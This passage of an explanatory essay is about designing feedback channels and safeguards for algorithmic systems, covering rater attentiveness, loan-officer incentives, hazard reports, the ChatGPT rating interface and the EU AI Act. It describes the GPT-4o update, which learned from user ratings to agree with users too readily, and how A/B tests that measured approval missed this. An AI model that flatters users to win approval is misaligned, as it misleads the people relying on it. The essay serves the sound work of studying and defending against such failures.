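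The operator has to learn from another source how often fully attentive users choose the stronger model. If they always choose it, a user with an attentiveness of 0.2 chooses it 60% of the time. A fully attentive user would show the same pattern if fully attentive users preferred the stronger model only 60% of the time. Cai and Li suggest having engineers or language experts label a few dozen examples to estimate how often fully attentive users choose the stronger model.

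One test of the method used 400 simulated users who each made 50 choices. A reward model made the attentive choices, and the rest were random. Training on the 80% of users who seemed most attentive produced better models than training on everyone's choices. On one set of prompts, this filtering raised the trained model's win rate against the original from 63% to 67% with one mix of users and from 58% to 64% with another. On a second set, the improvements were 6 points and 1 point. Filtering didn't help when both answers came from the same model, because attentive and careless users made indistinguishable choices.

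Real users may differ in ways that the simulation left out. Someone who prefers short answers might often choose the weaker model for good reason, and the operator would discard that person's feedback as careless. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or taking their prompts into account, but the operator would then have fewer choices from which to estimate each group's preferences. Users must also sometimes read answers from a worse model so that the operator can assess the users' feedback.

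An attentive user can still be dishonest. A user who wants to promote one company could choose carefully on 48 ordinary questions and lie on the two that mention it. The operator would probably classify this user as attentive and train on all 50 choices.

### When the system's answer is worth more than the bonus

Suppose a loan officer earns a $200 commission whenever the bank's software approves a loan, and the bank pays $1 for each honest report about a customer. Even if the bank could always recognise an honest report, the officer would gain by lying whenever a false report raised the chance of approval by more than half a percentage point, because 0.5% of $200 is $1. At the bank that Berg and colleagues studied, changing a single figure could turn a rejection into an approval.

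A $1 bonus might be enough if the officer's report were one of a thousand and rarely changed the result. If the report decides the result, the bonus has to exceed $200, and the bank would pay more for each honest report than for each loan.

Peer prediction would cost even more. In the example with chatbot answers, honesty paid only about 7 cents more. To make it outweigh $200, the operator would have to multiply the differences between payments by about 2,900, so the highest and lowest payments for a single report would be about $2,600 apart. Weighting by past accuracy wouldn't stop the officer either, since an officer with years of accurate reports would have enough influence to give some up for $200.

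A penalty can work where a bonus can't, because the bank imposes it only on the officers it catches. If dismissal would cost an officer $20,000, a 1% chance of detection is enough to offset the commission. But the bank has to be able to discover the lie, which is hard when an officer just leaves out a debt.

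## How should a feedback channel be designed?

Penalties for lying deter people only if the operator can tell which reports are false. This is hardest for the most valuable reports, the ones that reveal a blind spot. They look much like false reports because both contradict the system, which shows no sign of trouble, and often most other people, who haven't noticed anything.

Suppose a navigation app covers 10,000 stretches of road, and 1% of them have a hazard that the app doesn't know about. One driver passes each stretch. Drivers report 80% of the real hazards, and also file false reports about 2% of the stretches without one. The operator receives 80 true reports and 198 false ones, so a single report has a 29% chance of being true. In odds, this is

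$$\frac{1}{99} \times \frac{0.8}{0.02} = \frac{40}{99},$$

where 1/99 is the odds of a hazard before anyone reports it, and 0.8/0.02 is how much likelier a report is when the hazard is real.

### What a second report adds

If a second driver who knows nothing about the first also reports the hazard, the odds multiply by 40 again and the probability rises to 94%. Suppose instead that the second report comes from a neighbour who also wants less traffic on the street. She reports 80% of real hazards too, but she backs up 75% of the first resident's false reports. Her report multiplies the odds by only 0.8/0.75, which takes the probability from 29% to 30%.

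If the second driver passes and reports nothing, that is also evidence, and the probability that the report is right falls from 29% to 8%. After another silent driver it is below 2%. An operator who follows the majority would delete the report. That would be reasonable if the report described a lorry lying across the road, which any driver would notice. But suppose a resident reports a dip that floods within an hour of heavy rain, and only residents know about it. Deleting her report would be a mistake. Drivers who pass on a dry day would report nothing whether or not she was right, so their silence is no evidence against her. Before counting the people who disagree with a report, an operator needs to know which of them could have noticed the problem.

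An operator can make a similar mistake by relying on the system's own confidence. If the system puts the chance of a hazard at 0.1% and the operator starts from that figure, one report raises it to only 4%. But in a blind spot, the system's confidence is unfounded. A better guide is how often past reports were right when the system was equally confident, which the operator can know only if it has investigated some of those reports.

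Investigating reports can be worthwhile even when many are false. Inspecting all 278 reported places would find 80 hazards, or one for every 3.5 inspections, compared with one for every 100 random inspections. If an inspection costs $20, it is worthwhile whenever finding a hazard is worth more than about $70. The operator could save most of this money by ignoring every report until a second driver confirms it, but it would then miss 36% of the hazards that two drivers pass and all of those that only one driver passes.

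The response can also depend on the probability of a hazard. A 29% chance may justify an inspection or a warning marked as unconfirmed, while a 94% chance may justify rerouting traffic. The main weakness of investigating lone reports is that liars can use up the inspectors' time. If drivers filed false reports about 10% of safe stretches instead of 2%, it would take more than 13 inspections to find each hazard.

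### Asking for observations

Asking people "Should traffic avoid this street?" invites a verdict, which mixes what they have seen with what they want. A feedback channel could instead ask "What is blocking the road, and which lane is it in?", which calls for an observation that someone else can check. Similarly, a bank could ask a loan officer whether a customer's employer has announced redundancies, and how the officer knows, instead of asking whether the customer will repay.

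Asking for evidence makes false reports harder to file, but it also discourages honest ones. Suppose the navigation app requires a photograph. Drivers then report only 40% of real hazards, but they file false reports about only 0.2% of the other stretches, so a single report has a 67% chance of being true. This is a good trade on a busy road, because if three drivers pass a hazard, there is still a 78% chance that at least one will report it. On a quiet road where only one driver passes, the operator would learn of 40 hazards in 100, instead of 80 without the requirement. Photographs are becoming easier to fake, so the advantage may shrink.

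If a feedback channel accepts only observations, people can't use it to object honestly. Timothy Connor reported imaginary crashes on Waze partly because he couldn't tell the app that his street was too narrow for commuters. An operator could add a separate form for objections, which staff would read and which would never change the map automatically. This would give some people a reason to stop lying, though it wouldn't satisfy those whose objections are rejected. It would also take staff time, and if nobody acted on the objections, people might go back to reporting imaginary crashes.

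### Asking only for what the software lacks

People can waste effort and add errors by telling an algorithm what it already knows. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, by Ibrahim, Kim and Tong, compares two ways of asking people to help with a forecast. One asks for a direct forecast, which is the person's own prediction. The other asks for a private information adjustment, which is how much the person thinks the algorithm should change its prediction to account for what only the person knows. Either answer then becomes an input to the algorithm.

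Suppose a supermarket's software predicts bread sales perfectly except for the effect of local events, such as a school fair, which typically move sales by 20 loaves. The manager knows about these events and can estimate their effect to within about 5 loaves. But to forecast total sales, she also has to repeat the software's calculation in her head, and she typically gets that part wrong by 15 loaves. If the operator subtracts the software's forecast from hers to estimate the effect of the fair, the result still includes that 15-loaf error.

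| What the operator uses | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Software alone | 400 |
| Software and the manager's direct forecast | 154 |
| Software and the manager's adjustment | 24 |

These figures assume that her errors are unrelated and that the operator gives her answer the best possible weight. If she could repeat the software's calculation perfectly, both questions would reduce the error to 24. If she were much worse at judging events, with a typical error of 20 loaves, the errors would be 244 and 200, so the choice of question would matter less. Ibrahim and colleagues prove that the same patterns hold in their models, and their experiments with students and Amazon Mechanical Turk workers supported these predictions.

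*Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* offers another reason to ask about private information separately. It proposes that people tend to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, and give their own the same weight whether or not they know something the algorithm doesn't. A manager who always ordered halfway between her prediction and the software's would add only 10 loaves for a fair that she expects to raise sales by 20. She would also change the order in ordinary weeks, when the software was right.

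To give a useful adjustment, the manager must know what data the software already uses. If its calendar includes the fair and she adds 20 loaves for it, the shop will allow for the fair twice. The operator can show her a list of that data but withhold the forecast, which could anchor her answer. Keeping the list accurate is harder for a complex model than for one with ten inputs.

The two questions also depend on the assumption that the person is trying to help. A manager whose boss blames her for empty shelves could ask for 40 extra loaves every week. If she has to give a reason for each adjustment, such as a local fair, someone can at least check it. But checking her reasons would not reveal a roadworks closure that she knew would keep customers away and chose not to mention.

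### What the buttons encourage

An interface also affects what people report, because some kinds of feedback take less effort than others. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 about the feedback they gave through its interface. It found that 76% had used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons, 63% had rated an answer after asking ChatGPT to regenerate it, and 29% had written a comment. Just over half of those who used the buttons did so at least about half the times they used ChatGPT, compared with about a quarter of those who wrote comments.

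In the survey, people who wrote comments mostly wanted to contribute to AI development or improve the model's performance. Concern about social or ethical problems was the least common of the main motives listed. Cooper and Zafiroglu argue that the design of the feedback features partly caused this pattern. The survey can't establish that, because nobody randomly gave some users a different interface to see whether their comments changed. People who use a chatbot for work may simply care most about whether it works.

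The sample was also mostly young and male, and recruitment partly targeted people who had given feedback, so the figures are weak evidence of how many ordinary users rate answers. They still suggest that an operator who offers both a button and a text box will get many more clicks than written explanations.

The interface limited feedback whatever the users' motives. People had to enter a prompt before they could rate anything, so someone who didn't use ChatGPT couldn't use the interface to report that it was spreading a false claim about them. Users also couldn't change a rating. The passenger who gave a thumbs-up to an imaginary booking couldn't have withdrawn the rating on learning at the airport that the booking didn't exist. Letting people revise their ratings would help, but the operator would have to keep the conversation and link it to the user for longer, which would reduce the user's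 privacy.

By May 2024, ChatGPT showed users a list of categories after a thumbs-down instead of the earlier text box. It also sometimes asked users to choose between two answers. Categories are quick to select and easy to count, but designers can list only the problems they have thought of. A user who finds a problem they missed may have to choose a category that doesn't fit, or give up. Designers can limit this by keeping a text box beside the list and having someone read a random sample of the comments. ChatGPT's interface has continued to change, so the 2023 percentages describe an earlier version.

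Even these simple features provided useful data. Cooper and Zafiroglu note that OpenAI combined users' reports of false answers with other labelled comparisons to train reward models, which reduced GPT-4's tendency to invent facts compared with GPT-3.5. But only 11% of the people who wrote comments recalled any follow-up from the company. Telling users what was done with their reports gives honest users a reason to continue, but it also shows dishonest users which reports succeed.

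### Finding evidence that the supplier doesn't control

Checking reports against outside data is one of the strongest protections when the people who supply them have a stake in the result. A loan officer can type a lower debt into a form but can't easily change another bank's records. At the bank Berg and colleagues studied, the outside credit score hardly changed while officers were improving the figures under their control. The bank could have compared the two and sent applications to an investigator whenever only the officer's entries improved.

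The outside data may miss the same problems the system misses. In the Waze case, for example, traffic speeds can contradict a false report on a busy road but not on an empty one. When the outside data couldn't have shown the problem, a person should review the report.

Other people, preferably with different interests, can provide the independent evidence. Suppose a shop owner on Connor's street depends on passing trade, and would falsely report a blockage only 0.1% of the time. If the owner confirms a resident's report, the probability of a real hazard rises from 29% to more than 99%. But an operator would have to ask about people's interests or infer them from personal data, and either could make honest people less willing to report. For some facts, such as what happened in a private conversation with a borrower, there may be no second witness.

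Differing interests also matter when the operator collects preferences. In the Pell Grant example, pooling the votes hid the low-income students' preference. An operator could recruit students who need the grant as well as students who don't, and report each group's ratings separately. This would require more ratings, because 100 ratings leave a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and getting the same precision for each of ten groups would take 1,000. Separate results would show that the groups disagree, but somebody would still have to choose whose preference prevails.

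### Limiting accounts and separating roles

Counting people instead of reports stops one person from winning by repetition. In an earlier example, a liar cast 100 votes for a false statement about a small company, and 15 of 20 honest users preferred the accurate answer. If the 100 votes came from one account and the operator counted at most three per account on any subject, the accurate answer would win 15 to 8 instead of losing 15 to 105. Like the median rule, this limit fails if the liar can easily open more accounts, since 34 accounts would allow 102 votes.

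The limit also restricts people who know a subject well. An accountant at the small company might correct 30 real errors, of which only three would count. An operator can reduce this problem by limiting only how much each account affects training, and sending the accountant's other 27 corrections to a person who can check them. The operator would still need a limit on unverified reports, since a liar could otherwise fill the review queue, but could relax it for people whose earlier reports had proved accurate.

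A bank could protect itself more directly by separating the person who supplies the facts from the person who gains from the loan. A clerk who earns no commission could enter the customer's debts from documents, while the loan officer added observations in a separate field. A false entry would then require a forged document or two people working together. The bank would have to pay for the extra work. Because the clerk would never meet the customer, the bank would still depend on the officer to report anything the officer had heard, such as that the customer's employer was about to close.

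The bank should also keep every version of an application, including the rejected ones, because the last one alone won't show a suspicious sequence of changes. But some changes correct honest typing errors, so penalizing every change would discourage officers from fixing mistakes. When a sequence looks suspicious, the bank should check the documents and use them to decide whether the changes were honest.

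Separating roles may also help a hospital get feedback from employees who fear that AI will replace them. One team could collect nurses' explanations of unusual cases, and the hospital could forbid managers to use them when choosing whose job to cut. This rule protects a nurse only from managers who would single her out. If the hospital improves its model with her explanation and then needs fewer nurses, she may lose her job without anyone breaking the rule. So she has reason to believe that sharing her explanations won't endanger her job only if the hospital also guarantees that job for some period, which could cost far more than the feedback is worth.

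### Testing updates before release

Even after careful checks, some bad feedback will reach the training data, so the operator needs to test what the system has learned before releasing it. The tests should use evidence that didn't guide the training, because reusing the same signal wouldn't test the system independently.

The GPT-4o update, which OpenAI had trained partly on users' ratings, shows how this can go wrong. Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test, in which a company gives a small number of users the new version and compares their responses with everyone else's. According to Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, OpenAI's A/B tests measured how long people used the product and how often they gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The update did well, but this was weak evidence that its answers were better, because the test partly measured the same approval the model had been trained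 to win.

The expert testers who felt that something was off were a more independent source, but *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that their instructions focused on tone and style and didn't mention sycophancy. Their complaint may have been easy to dismiss because it was vague and the ratings were precise. Investigating this outlier would have meant delaying the release until someone found out what the testers were noticing.

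A direct test of whether a new version of a system agrees with users too readily can be small. Suppose an operator writes 200 conversations in which a user states a false or harmful belief. If the old version agrees in 10 of them and the new one in 30, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But an operator can write this test only if someone has already thought of the problem. Outside testers with no specific instructions may notice other problems, so an operator needs both kinds of test.

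Users' ratings may be more useful for finding problems than for rewarding answers. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's remark that a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong". An operator could send answers with a thumbs-down to reviewers, instead of training the model directly to avoid that rating. A malicious or mistaken rating would then waste a few minutes of a reviewer's time without changing the model. This misses answers that users wrongly like, so the operator also has to check a random sample of answers with a thumbs-up.

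The old version stays in use while an update is tested. In the earlier example, drift added one percentage point of error each week, so a two-week test would add two points to the average error. Testing is worth the added error if it is likely to catch something worse. An operator can make small corrections quickly, such as marking one road as closed, and save the longer tests for updates that change how the system treats every case.

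### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires some of these protections for high-risk systems, such as those used for recruitment and credit scoring. *Article 14* requires providers, the organisations that develop these systems or put them on the market, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, providers must enable the people overseeing a system to understand its limits, detect anomalies, override its outputs, stop it safely, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output.

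A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as recognising people by their faces at a distance. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national lawmakers may waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

A second reviewer catches fewer errors when both reviewers tend to make the same ones. Suppose each reviewer accepts 10% of false face matches. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept only 1% of them. But if half of each reviewer's mistakes involve faces so alike that anyone would accept them, both will accept about 5.3%.

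Article 14 of the EU AI Act is mainly about people who trust the machine too much. It requires the two people who confirm a biometric match to have competence, training and authority, but doesn't address whether they gain from the result. A loan officer who earns a commission could understand the software, resist automation bias and still override it to earn the commission.

Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act addresses feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. *It's complicated* (Meding, 2025) explains that these systems must be designed to reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence their later inputs. This could cover a loop like the one at the hospital that scanned only well-insured patients for strokes.

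The rule applies only to systems that keep learning once they are on the market or in use. If the hospital's model stayed fixed and a developer trained a new version on the hospital's records, Article 15(4) might not apply. But Meding notes that Article 10 requires an examination of training data for harmful biases, especially where outputs influence later inputs. A loan officer's false entry is a different problem, because the error starts with a person and not with the system's output. Article 15 also covers deliberate manipulation of training data, but as a cybersecurity matter.

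It remains uncertain what these duties require in practice. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) finds the Act's robustness provisions too vague, and technical standards are still supposed to supply much of the detail. Under the European Commission's *Recital 155*, providers should monitor systems after release so that they can learn from experience and respond to risks from those that keep learning. The recital supports collecting feedback but doesn't specify how a provider should weigh one informed complaint against a thousand satisfied users.

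Companies that build on someone else's model may also lack information about it. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank to turn the Act's requirements into questions for developers of recruitment software. They found that these developers can struggle to get the technical information they need from the language model's supplier. A recruitment firm could record every correction its own staff make and still not know whose ratings had shaped the model it bought.

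Most of these duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved their start date to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I. It did so partly because the technical standards were late. Most high-risk systems already on the market by those dates will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

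### Matching safeguards to motives

Operators can combine these safeguards with payments, check questions and rules about overrides. The right combination depends on what the supplier stands to gain.

| Supplier and motive | Safeguard | What it fails to catch |
|---|---|---|
| Paid rater who wants to save effort | Hidden check questions, with lost pay or dismissal for repeated failures | A rater who uses a chatbot that can pass the checks |
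| Employee who earns a commission on approvals | A colleague without a commission enters the facts, and the operator compares them with outside records | A debt or warning sign that only the employee knows about |
| Employee who fears replacement | A job guarantee, and a rule against using the employee's explanations to choose whose job to cut | Knowledge that the employee still keeps back, because nobody knows to ask for it |
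| Employee who wants to avoid blame | Review of decisions that follow the system's advice as well as those that reject it | Bad decisions whose outcomes nobody can observe |
| User who wants an agreeable answer | Later checks of whether the answer worked, and tests for sycophancy before release | Harmful answers that users like and no test covers |
| Person who wants a decision in their favour | A separate way to object, and independent checks of factual claims | A false claim about something that no other person or data source recorded |
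| Person who wants to promote a company or product | A limit on each account's influence over each subject | Many accounts, or many real people who coordinate their answers |
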